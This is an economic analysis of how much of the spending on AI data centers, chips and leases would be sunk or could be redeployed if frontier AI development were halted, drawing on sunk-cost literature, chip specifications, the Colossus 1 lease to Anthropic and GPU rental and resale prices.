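# Whether AI compute investments are sunk or can be put to other uses

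## What it means for an AI investment to be sunk or redeployable

The most capable AI models depend on data centers full of specialized chips, and AI companies and their suppliers have spent or pledged hundreds of billions of dollars to build them. An investment is sunk to the extent that its owner cannot recover the money by selling the asset or using it for something else. It is redeployable if the owner can move it to another use or another user at a modest loss. The distinction matters for safety policy. If a company or a government stopped a line of AI development as too dangerous, owners of equipment with no other use would lose nearly all its remaining value and have a strong reason to resist, while owners who could use their equipment for other work would lose much less.

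The research institute Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, estimated that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, would need $32 billion of construction and computing equipment and about as much electricity as the city of Seattle. A site of this kind consists of:

- accelerators, which are chips for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs (one common Nvidia rack, a cabinet about two meters tall, holds 72 of them);
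- networking, meaning the switches and cables that let thousands of accelerators work on one job, and the fiber lines to the outside world;
- the building and its cooling. The Nvidia rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, so operators run liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips instead of relying on fans and air conditioning;
- a grid connection, with its substations;
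- a power supply, often gas turbines on the site, with diesel generators for emergencies;
- contracts for chips, computing capacity, electricity and loans, many of which run for years.

Most of the money goes to computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for the hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The hardware also wears out or goes out of date sooner than the rest. Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt site puts the annual cost at 24 cents per dollar spent on servers and networking and 13 cents per dollar spent on the building, because it assumes a shorter life for the servers. The site would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years, and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. The hardware is therefore the largest investment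 that a halt could strand, but it would lose value quickly even without a halt.

Companies use accelerators for training and inference. Training uses data to repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the model, for instance to answer a user's question. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to how its attempts score. It involves a lot of inference because the model has to run to try anything. A halt may cover training but not inference, and much of what follows depends on that possibility.

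### How much of an outlay is sunk

Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, defines a sunk cost as an expenditure that a firm has made and cannot recover, even if it goes out of business. He distinguishes it from a fixed cost, an ongoing expense such as head-office salaries, which ends when the firm shuts down. At a data center, wages are a fixed cost, while the money spent on foundations is sunk. The two can be confused because accountants spread the price of a building over many years, so the yearly charge looks like an expense that closing the building would save. Pindyck argues that closing it saves nothing, because the firm spent the money at the start.

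Asset specificity makes an outlay sunk. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) describes specific assets as those that lose productive value when redeployed to alternative uses and users. The forms he lists include physical, site, dedicated and human specificity, and an AI site has some of each. An accelerator's circuits suit AI arithmetic better than most other computing (physical). A substation is expensive to move (site). A supplier may have added capacity for one customer (dedicated), and engineers learn the quirks of one company's systems (human).

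Specificity is partly a choice. Williamson notes that a buyer can often choose a less specific design at some sacrifice in performance. The price of flexibility can be moderate. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro 2001) reports a visit to a car plant where managers said they had paid an extra 10 or 15 percent for machine tools that were easy to reconfigure.

In older industries the sunk part is usually large. Ramey and Shapiro followed the equipment of three aerospace plants in southern California that wound down in the 1990s, after the Cold War, and estimated that it sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. Part of the loss came from features that only aerospace firms valued. One wind tunnel could produce winds of 270 miles an hour, but its new owner rented it to bicycle-helmet designers and architects, who mostly needed much lower speeds. Many kinds of firm can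 use metalworking machines, but Asplund (2000), in *What Fraction of a Capital Investment is Sunk Costs?*, found that a firm could expect to recover only 20 to 50 percent of the price of a new one after installing it.

Kermani and Ma (2020), in *Asset Specificity of Non-Financial Firms*, collected the liquidation estimates that American companies file in bankruptcy. They found an average recovery of 33 percent of cost net of depreciation for plant, property and equipment, ranging from close to 70 percent in transportation to under 10 percent in certain services. Three physical attributes explained around 40 percent of the differences between industries: how cheaply an owner can move the asset, how long it lasts and how standardized it is. Accelerators are standardized and easy to move but short-lived, while a data center building lasts but can't be moved, so there is little reason to expect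 all of a site's assets to be equally redeployable.

These studies probably understate what an AI company could salvage. They measure the prices outside buyers pay, or appraisers' estimates of those prices, for the equipment of a firm that is closing a plant or might have to liquidate. A company that stops one line of AI development but stays in business can use its accelerators for other work, avoiding the discount and moving costs of a sale. How much of its investment is sunk depends on the equipment's value in its best alternative use, which may not be resale.

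### The cost of halting

Two quantities describe the owner's position at the moment of decision. The continuation value, V, is what the asset would earn from now on if the line went ahead. The alternative-use value, A, is what it would earn from now on in its best use outside the halted line, after the cost of converting it. With P for the price paid:

sunk share = 1 − A / P

cost of halting = V − A

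Suppose an asset cost 100 and would earn 90 if kept in its current use. If it would earn 70 elsewhere, 30 percent of the price is sunk and stopping the current use costs the owner 20. If it would earn only 10 elsewhere, 90 percent is sunk and stopping costs 80. The price and the expected earnings from continuing are the same in both cases, but the owner loses four times as much by stopping when the asset is specialized. The table adds two more cases.

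| Case | P | V | A | Sunk share | Cost of halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable equipment | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30% | 20 |
| Specialized equipment | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 80 |
| Reusable equipment, very profitable line | 100 | 300 | 70 | 30% | 230 |
| Specialized equipment, failed line | 100 | 5 | 10 | 90% | −5 |

The added cases show that the sunk share of an investment does not determine the cost of halting. Halting can be very expensive even when the equipment is easy to reuse, if the line was expected to earn profits that no other use can match. An owner whose line has failed gains by stopping, no matter how much of the purchase price is lost. Evidence that AI chips have other uses is therefore not enough to establish the cost of halting, because it bears on A but not on V.

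V − A does not depend on the price paid for the asset. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, made the same subtraction for a printing press. The press costs its owner $4,000 a day in amortized capital. A publisher leases it for $5,500 a day and the owner pays $1,500 to run it, so V is $4,000. A second publisher would pay $3,500, so A is $2,000 after running costs, and losing the first publisher would cost the owner $2,000 a day. With no second publisher in reach, the press would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere, and the loss would be $3,000. Neither loss depends on the capital cost. Klein and colleagues called this kind of gap a quasi-rent and cared about it because it gives the first publisher bargaining power over the owner. The publisher can force the rent down by almost $2,000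 a day before the owner does better by switching to the second publisher. A data center owner with one large AI customer is exposed in the same way.

Payments the owner owes whether or not the line continues also drop out of V − A, though they can still distort the choice of a company short of cash.

V and A include the owner's earnings but not harm to other people. A government weighing a halt would compare the harm it expects from the line with the loss from stopping, of which V − A is the owner's part. The owner bears all of V − A but perhaps little of the harm, so it can have good private reasons to fight a halt that is worth making.

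### Rational lock-in and the sunk-cost fallacy

Owners have a sound reason to resist stopping when A is low and V is higher, because continuing pays better. But they may also resist because of the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of treating money already spent as a reason to continue. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports an experiment in which students were asked about funding a plane that a competitor had already beaten. When the rest of the budget was gone, 41 of 48 would spend the last tenth to finish the plane, but only 10 of 60 would spend the same sum to start it.

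Past spending can change the right decision by reducing what remains to be spent. A project that costs 100 and will earn 60 is not worth starting. Once the builder has spent 50, finishing costs another 50 and earns 60, so V is 10. If the half-built structure has no other use, A is zero and the builder should finish. Arkes and Blumer cite a nuclear industry executive who said the trick was to get plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed, since nobody would stop the industry with a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground. They treat this as a bet on irrational reasoning, but it would work about as well on a perfectly rational regulator, because a half-built reactor is worth very little for any other use. An AI developer can use the same tactic only to the extent that its sites are specialized.

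We can separate the two motives by imagining that the owner had received the equipment as a gift. V and A would be unchanged, so rational lock-in would remain, but the fallacy would disappear. The test is hard to apply because V is a forecast, often made by the people who spent the money. Arkes and Blumer's students also rated the plane's chance of financial success higher when told that most of the budget was gone, at 41 out of 100 rather than 34.

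The sunk share of an investment matters a great deal before the purchase. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At 10 percent interest, building now has a net value of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net value of $386. Waiting is better because the builder could not recover the $800 if the price fell. If a buyer stood ready to refund it in full, building now would be better. By the same logic, an AI company that took the prospect of a halt seriously would buy more flexible equipment or buy later. Similarly, if a halt might be lifted, an owner who converts a site at great expense can no longer return cheaply to the old work, and may reasonably leave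 the site idle for a while even when conversion looks slightly better on today's figures.

### Four scopes of a halt

A depends on which uses remain, and that depends on how much stops. Four scopes cover most of the possibilities.

1. One training run. A company cancels a run and gives the accelerators to its next job. It sells nothing, and unless the cancelled run was exceptionally valuable, A is close to V.
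2. One company's line. The company gives up a family of models while its rivals carry on. It can train other models, run the ones it already has, or rent and sell hardware to those rivals.
3. All frontier training. Every developer stops training models at the leading edge of capability, by law or by agreement. Inference on existing models continues, and so does the training of smaller ones.
4. Most advanced AI. Developers also stop running their most capable models. Older and narrower models remain, along with computing that has nothing to do with AI.

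Pindyck's distinction between firm-specific and industry-specific assets corresponds to the difference between the second scope and the third. An advertising campaign is firm-specific because it is worthless to anyone else. A steel mill is industry-specific. Other steel companies could run it, but during a steel slump it is a bad investment for all of them. Accelerators are not firm-specific, and that is mostly enough for an owner to redeploy them when a single run or a single company stops. If every developer stops at once, the owner needs buyers or uses outside frontier training, and has to compete for them with everyone else who has unused chips.

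If one company stops training new models and moves its accelerators to inference while rivals release better models, its customers may leave, which would reduce what those accelerators earn. If every developer stops, existing models stay competitive for longer. A company could therefore lose more by stopping alone than by stopping along with everyone else, provided that demand for existing models is large enough to absorb the chips no longer used for training.

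## What else AI chips can be used for

AI chips are the largest cost of an AI data center, so the cost of halting an AI project depends heavily on what else the chips can do. They specialize in multiplying large grids of numbers, which many kinds of computing rely on. But jobs differ in how precise the numbers must be, how much memory they need and how often one chip has to wait for another. A chip that suits AI training may do another job at full speed, at a fraction of it, or not at all.

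### What decides whether a chip can change jobs

A chip of a given size can do more arithmetic per second when the numbers use fewer bits. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, but that is enough for much of the arithmetic in a neural network, because the output depends on billions of parameters and a small error in one rarely matters. Scientists who simulate fluids or molecules usually need 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits, because they repeat a calculation over many thousands of steps and each rounding error carries into the next. Chipmakers have been moving away from these scientists' needs. Nvidia advertises its new Rubin chip at about 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), which compiles published specifications and reports no measurements of its own. One of its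 three authors works at Nvidia.

Memory matters most when a chip runs a finished language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. Ali and colleagues give a lower limit on the time this takes:

time per token ≥ (W + C) / B

To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored conversation from memory, so its speed is limited by its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a GPU found in many AI data centers, reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least 21 milliseconds and a single user gets at most 48 tokens per second. The H100 can perform about 300 arithmetic operations for every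 byte it reads from memory, but a model serving between one and eight users needs only 1 to 8, which leaves at least 97 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Operators use more of that capacity by serving hundreds of users with each reading of the parameters, but each user then waits longer.

A chip may also have too little memory. With a model of this size, a conversation of 128,000 tokens, which a programming agent can build up, takes 20 gigabytes on top of the model itself. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, which is too little to hold both, but the newer H200 has 141, which is enough.

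Training a large model uses thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of every step, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished and they have all exchanged results. This requires an expensive network and works best when the chips are identical. A finished model can run on a few chips, or on a rack if it is very large, and separate copies don't need to communicate. Most other uses therefore have little need for the network that a training cluster's owner paid for.

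Software can limit what a chip can be used for, even when its hardware is suitable. Most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, and moving one to a Google or Amazon chip means rewriting and retuning the parts that depend on CUDA. A large developer can afford this work. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. A smaller firm may have used only one kind of chip.

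Distance from users adds little to a chatbot's response time. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber, so a user 2,000 kilometers from the data center waits an extra 20 milliseconds, round trip, for an answer that may take several seconds to write. The same delay would be more of a nuisance to someone playing a video game on a remote computer. Laws on where data is kept can be a bigger obstacle than distance. Anthropic says that customers in financial services, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region to comply with such rules, and a training site in another country doesn't meet that need.

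### General chips and narrow ones

Accelerators fall into three broad groups. Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs on the open market. Large cloud companies design their own chips, such as the TPU and Trainium, mainly for their own data centers. Inference appliances, from firms such as Groq and Cerebras, keep the model in very fast on-chip memory. The table gives the published specifications that Ali and colleagues list.

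| Chip | Group | Memory per chip | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | GPU | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | GPU | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | GPU | 192 GB | about 8 TB/s |
| Google TPU v7 | cloud company's chip | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium3 | cloud company's chip | 144 GB | about 4.9 TB/s |
| Groq 3 | inference appliance | 0.5 GB | about 150 TB/s |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | inference appliance | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s |

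The cloud companies' chips are close to GPUs in memory, and Ali and colleagues put the two groups in one category. They call it the general-purpose baseline and the only platform on which training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and inference coexist. The owner of a GPU can rent it to almost any AI company or sell it. A Trainium chip runs Amazon's software in Amazon's data centers, so it would most likely reach a new user through Amazon's cloud. That is a modest handicap for Amazon, which already has cloud customers, but it would be a large one for a lender who had to seize the chips and find a buyer.

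Inference appliances generate tokens much faster than GPUs but are much less flexible. A 70-gigabyte model that fits on one H100 needs at least 140 Groq 3 chips. Nvidia, which has licensed Groq's design, sells the Groq 3 only for use alongside its GPUs. The GPU processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and the Groq chips generate the answer. Amazon pairs Cerebras systems with Trainium3 in the same way. If an appliance didn't suit a new model, its operator could go back to using GPUs alone. A company that trains models couldn't use Groq chips alone, because they can't do training.

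A halt on frontier training would barely affect Groq's chips, because no one trains on them. A halt that also stopped developers from running their most capable models would affect inference appliances most, because they can do little besides run smaller language models. GPUs could run those models too, and would still have the other uses below.

The appliances also limit what a GPU can earn if its owner moves it to inference. Ali and colleagues report that services running models of about 70 billion parameters on GPUs give each user roughly 30 to 200 tokens per second, while Cerebras claims 2,100 for a model of that size. The two measurements were made under different conditions, and a GPU operator can give each user more speed by serving fewer people at once. But agents that work through long chains of dependent steps benefit from speed more than chat users do, so GPUs from training clusters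 would be at a disadvantage in that market.

### Other uses, from the closest to the most distant

The easiest way to reuse AI chips is for another company's models. These need the same arithmetic and precision, and most of the software is also the same if both companies use Nvidia chips. The owner loses the time it takes to move the new tenant in and whatever it spent tuning the site for its own models. This is also the only alternative that fully uses a training network, but most of the demand for it would disappear if every frontier developer stopped at the same time.

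The next use is running existing models, though this gives up most of the value of the network and, when few users share a chip, leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused. Reading prompts takes a lot of arithmetic and writing answers takes fast memory, so an owner can recover some of that capacity by giving the two jobs to separate pools of chips. Research that Ali and colleagues cite found that this let a system handle 2 to 7 times as many requests within the same time limits. An owner with several generations of chips can assign each to the pool it suits. Chips used for reinforcement learning need the least adjustment because that work already involves a lot of inference.

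Many training chips end up in inference anyway. Several experts told Duffy for a December 2025 CNN article, *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, that a chip is useful for training large language models for 18 months to three years and can then do lighter work for several more. The computer scientist David Bader estimated that this second stage lasts around five years. If training halted, a chip near the end of its training life would move to lighter work only a few months early, but a new chip would lose its most valuable years. Bader also estimated that about 9 percent of GPUs fail each year. At that rate, an owner who bought no replacements would lose nearly four in ten chips over five years.

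Recommendation and advertising systems are neural networks that choose which post, video or ad to show someone. They tolerate low-precision arithmetic, which suits AI chips. But many of them also store a list of numbers for every user and item in a table that can be far larger than one chip's memory. Each prediction looks up scattered entries in that table, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. Meta and Google can quickly move chips from language models to ad ranking because they have the users, data and advertisers. A company that only develops language models would have to rent its chips to them.

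AI chips are less useful for scientific computing. A simulation that needs 64-bit numbers can use only the small part of an AI chip that handles them, and the cloud companies designed their chips for neural networks, which have almost no use for 64-bit arithmetic. To work around this, programmers can solve a set of equations roughly in low precision and then correct the answer in a few 64-bit steps, and some fields now train neural networks to imitate a simulation, as weather forecasters have done. Both methods need new software, and neither works for every problem. Universities and government laboratories also have far less money to spend on computing than AI companies do, so science could absorb only a small part of a large fleet even if every program ran well on it.

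AI chips are least suited to graphics, although GPUs started out as graphics chips. Nvidia's H100 has no display outputs or ray-tracing circuits, which calculate how light falls on a scene, and most of its space is used for AI arithmetic. A film studio could still render scenes on it with software written for general computation, but a cheaper chip made for graphics would be a better choice. TPU, Trainium and Groq chips are nearly worthless for graphics.

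### A 70-billion-parameter model on $60 chips

Inference can keep chips in use long after they stop being useful for training. Nvidia's V100 came out in 2018 at $10,000, and by March 2026 a used one cost about $60 in bulk. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built the DumpsterCluster, a cluster of 128 V100s, entirely from second-hand parts and ran it for a year. They bought the GPUs in 2024 at about $200 each and spent around $32,000 in all. The same cluster would have cost $22,000 in March 2026, whereas a new system of eight B200s costs $600,000.

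A V100 in this cluster has only 16 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers had to spread a large model over many chips. Standard software splits each layer among several chips, which then combine their results over a fast link before moving to the next layer, but old chips have slow links. Cao and colleagues instead gave each chip at least one whole layer and passed the results down a line, with up to 80 chips in a row for LLaMA-70B, an openly available model from Meta. This needs only 3.125 gigabytes per second between chips, while the links inside each group of four can carry 300. The servers' CPUs handled the transfers so the GPUs could keep computing. The team also stress-tested the used GPUs before installing them and kept 10 percent more than it needed, since older chips fail more often.

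The V100s did well on a small model and less well on a large one. On LLaMA-70B, Cao and colleagues report a peak of 0.20 tokens per second per dollar for V100s, 0.13 for used H100s and 0.06 for the new B200 system. The comparison with the B200s favors the V100s because it uses the price of bare GPUs for the V100s and the price of a complete system for the B200s. At 0.20 per dollar, $7,680 of V100s produce about 1,500 tokens per second. Dividing that by the full cluster's $22,000 price gives 0.07 tokens per second per dollar, hardly better than the B200s. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the V100s keep their advantage after the correction, at about 10 tokens per second per dollar against 0.84.

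Electricity is a bigger problem. At their rated maximum of 300 watts each, 128 V100s draw about 38 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running them for a year costs about $27,000, more than the cluster itself. The eight B200s produce over 20 times as many tokens on the larger model. Cao and colleagues conclude that old chips have a lower total cost only where electricity is cheap. They estimate that, on a grid with average carbon emissions, second-hand systems cause about 4 times as many emissions per token as current hardware on the small model and over 40 times as many on the large one.

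Chips idled by a halt today could run large models without the elaborate workaround these V100s needed, since an H100 has five times the memory of a V100 and a B200 has twelve times. The experiment suggests that a chip can keep running large models for many years, but once newer chips do the same work on far less power, it is only worth using for small models or where electricity is very cheap.

### The lease of Colossus 1

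The largest known case of a company handing its accelerators to another AI developer is Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its language model, Grok. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that xAI converted an existing factory and had the first cluster running in 122 days. This haste later caused trouble because xAI installed chips as it could get them. The investment bank Mirae Asset Securities counted roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. When a training run uses all of them, the GB200s finish each step first and sit idle until the H100s finish.

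Mirae estimated that xAI used 11 percent of its chips' theoretical computing power, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google. Internal documents seen by the *New York Times* put the figure higher, but still at less than half of the site's capacity in 2025, according to TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can't compete'*. The two figures may measure different things, since a chip can be busy all day and still do only a small part of the arithmetic it is capable of, but by either measure much of Colossus 1's capacity was wasted.

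SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, acquired xAI in February 2026. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into communication delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and that the site's network was aging. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel 10 miles of fiber, while Cerebras quotes 2 microseconds for the links between its wafers in a single rack. No chatbot user would notice an 80-microsecond delay, but chips that train together have to wait for each other at every step.

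Inference, or running finished models, doesn't need chips to work in sync, so the mixture of chips at Colossus 1 mattered much less to a company that wanted them for inference. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and would have access within the month. It said it would use the capacity to serve Claude subscribers. The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits of Claude Code, its programming tool, on paid plans, and credited this deal and other recent ones.

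Building a new site of that size takes years. The handover could be quick because everything stayed in place. According to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026), the site already had power, cooling, networking and operations. Colossus 1 is therefore good evidence that a cluster can change users in weeks, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to chips if their owner had to remove and sell them.

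Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown soon announced an extension of the deal to Colossus II, a newer site with more up-to-date chips, the business news site Verdict reported. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the total across the two sites at roughly 325,000 GPUs. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026, according to the prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing, quoted by Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported a total of nearly $45 billion over three years. Google then agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month.

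By October the figure for Anthropic had almost tripled. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it would spend up to $120.5 billion under agreements running through 2029, with spending of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* notes that either side can cancel the agreements.

The terms for ending the agreements have changed since May. Musk described the original arrangement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Under those terms, either company could have given notice from about August 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two prospectuses and found that either company can still give 90 days' notice, but only after minimum terms that end in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors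 put the earliest exits at early April and the end of May 2027, while Infobae, an Argentine news site, calculated late April and late June. They may have assumed that the minimum terms end on different days of the month, which would roughly explain the gap.

Sridhar Tayur, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX could use the clause to take the chips back if Grok needed them, and that customers could use it to leave if they found cheaper capacity.

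SpaceX gave up very little to make this deal. Its AI business had $3.2 billion in revenue and an operating loss of about $6.4 billion in 2025, while the leases to Anthropic and Google, under their original terms, would bring in about $26 billion a year. The *New York Times* reported that in August 2026 Musk renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". Colossus 1 was probably worth more leased out than used for SpaceX's own AI business, which would not be true for a company whose models sold well.

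The lease also depended on a shortage. An analyst at Moody's told Quiroz-Gutierrez that demand for AI computing exceeded supply and that SpaceX could charge a premium to customers who needed it immediately. The tenants were two of Grok's strongest rivals. If every frontier developer had stopped training at the same time, Anthropic would still have had subscribers to serve on its existing models, but it could have used its own training chips to serve them. IDC describes the Colossus 1 capacity as for both training and inference, and Anthropic hasn't published the split.

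Whether Anthropic will stay is uncertain. Infobae knew of no notice from either side by mid-November 2026, but it mentioned an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, according to which the contract would not run past mid-2027. According to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 25 November that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s and that SpaceX was looking for new tenants who could move in early in 2027. *降幅约 20%~35%*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the report as saying only that Anthropic might not renew. The number of chips matches Mirae's count of H200s in Colossus 1, but neither article names the data center, and neither company had responded to questions when Sen wrote.

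Musk, by contrast, told a *New York Times* conference on 18 November that Anthropic was very likely to keep renting and wanted another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. Sen reports that Musk also warned that demand could weaken if governments imposed extreme restrictions on AI.

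## What the chips are worth in their next use

An owner who takes an accelerator off a halted project can rent it out, sell it, or use it for other work inside the company. The rent, the resale price and the extra revenue from the new work are three ways to estimate A, the alternative-use value. All the recorded rents and resale prices come from a market where AI companies were still buying chips for training. They are fair estimates of A if one company stops training, but too high if every company does.

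### The rental price of an H100

The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), describes three rental markets: hourly rentals that customers can end at any time, contracts of three months to three years, and reservations of whole clusters by AI labs for four or five years. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and publishes the middle half of the prices they report for a one-year H100 contract. It also brokers some rentals, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

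The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows those contracts alongside a composite index that combines contract and posted prices and gives the largest clouds the most weight.

| Period | One-year contract, $ per GPU-hour | Composite index, $ per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 3.91 |
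| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | – |

The midpoint price for a one-year contract fell 44 percent, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. The price for customers who rent by the hour fell much more steeply, from about $8 at its peak to around $2.50. The fall in the contract price is the better guide to A, because the owner of a large idle cluster would rent it out by contract. Critics of AI spending usually quote the hourly rental price.

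The composite index did not show the recovery because providers seldom change their posted prices, and by February 2026 there was nothing left to rent by the hour at any posted price. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage mainly to coding agents and the growing use of openly available models. Memory also became so expensive that some operators delayed new clusters. AI labs made the shortage worse by renewing their H100 contracts, in some cases for four more years, instead of returning the chips.

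Later figures are less reliable. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, reported in the autumn of 2026 that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January and H200 rents 160 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. On 16 October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). By 28 November, an "implied" H100 price had reached $2.95 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). EconoTimes doesn't name the indexes behind these numbers, and they can't be read as a continuation of the SemiAnalysis series. CF Benchmarks (2026), which launched its own H100 index in July, says no single reference price for renting these chips is widely established.

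At $2.35 an hour, an H100 that is always rented brings in about $20,600 a year. At the October 2025 low, it would have brought in $14,900. The chip draws 700 watts at its rated maximum. If the rest of the server and the cooling draw another 700 watts, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $1,000 a year. Staff, networking and the building cost more than that, but an H100 was worth running even at the bottom of the market.

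### What a used chip sells for

When the hardware trader Luxor started its price index, servers with eight refurbished H100s were on offer at a median of $30,750 per GPU, according to Hashrate Index's *Announcement*. New H100 servers were on offer at $40,555 per GPU, so the refurbished ones were 24 percent cheaper. These are asking prices, and the highest was about 1.7 times the lowest. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) gives a somewhat lower range of $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100. Barkr values GPUs for lenders who accept them as collateral, so it benefits if lenders consider GPUs sound collateral.

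According to Barkr, a GPU loses 30 to 40 percent of its list price in its first year of use and then holds its value for two to four years. Barkr's resale index reached a record in March 2026, when hourly rents were 60 to 70 percent below their peak. Barkr concludes that the resale and rental markets no longer move together, but prices for one-year rental contracts were rising quickly that month, so the two markets may still be linked through contract prices rather than hourly rents.

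Chips can hold their value for a few years, but not indefinitely. Barkr puts the A100, which came out in 2020, at $10,000 to $15,000. The buyers of the second-hand cluster described earlier paid about $60 each that spring for V100s in bulk, and the V100 is only one generation older. Somewhere between those two ages or designs, a chip stops being worth its place in a data center, and its price falls almost to nothing.

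Barkr values an H100 server in a data center with secure power well above the same server in a warehouse, because power and space are scarcer than chips. It also finds that eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as single cards. An owner who leaves the chips in the data center and changes the tenant, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1, therefore gets more than one who has to remove them.

Buyers don't seem to expect 2026 rents to last. A used H100 sells for $30,750, about 18 months of rent at the March price, before running costs. A buyer who expected four more years at that rent would pay much more. According to MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* (2026), John Arnold, a former energy trader on Meta's board, has called the market "backwardated", meaning that computing costs more today than for delivery later. Prices quoted in China suggest a gentler decline. Shanghai Metals Market's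 *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a five-year offer at 84,000 yuan per server per month, against 87,000 for a one-year lease, though no customer had yet signed the five-year one. Since A is the sum of what a chip will earn from now on, it depends more on which of these views is right than on the current rent.

### The cascade from training to batch work

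The usual argument that chips keep their value is that they move to easier work as they age. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) divides a GPU's life into three stages of two years each:

1. training the most capable models;
2. live inference, where a user is waiting for an answer;
3. batch inference and data analysis, where the work can run overnight.

SiliconANGLE discloses that many of the companies it discusses are its sponsors. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports a similar case from the research firm Alpine Macro, which notes that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity and that better software has made the A100 two to three times faster than at launch.

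Chris Brightman of the asset manager Research Affiliates argues that chips lose money in the later stages. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully 2026) reports his estimate that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but would lose over $4,400 in its fourth. He counts a yearly share of the purchase price as a cost. That is right when deciding whether to buy a chip, but A should exclude it because the money is already spent. If an owner spread a $30,000 purchase over six years, the yearly share would be $5,000, and removing it would turn a $4,400 loss into a small gain. Actual rents have also been higher than he forecast. H100s bought in 2023 reached their fourth year in 2026, when SemiAnalysis found customers renewing at the same rates they had agreed two or three years before.

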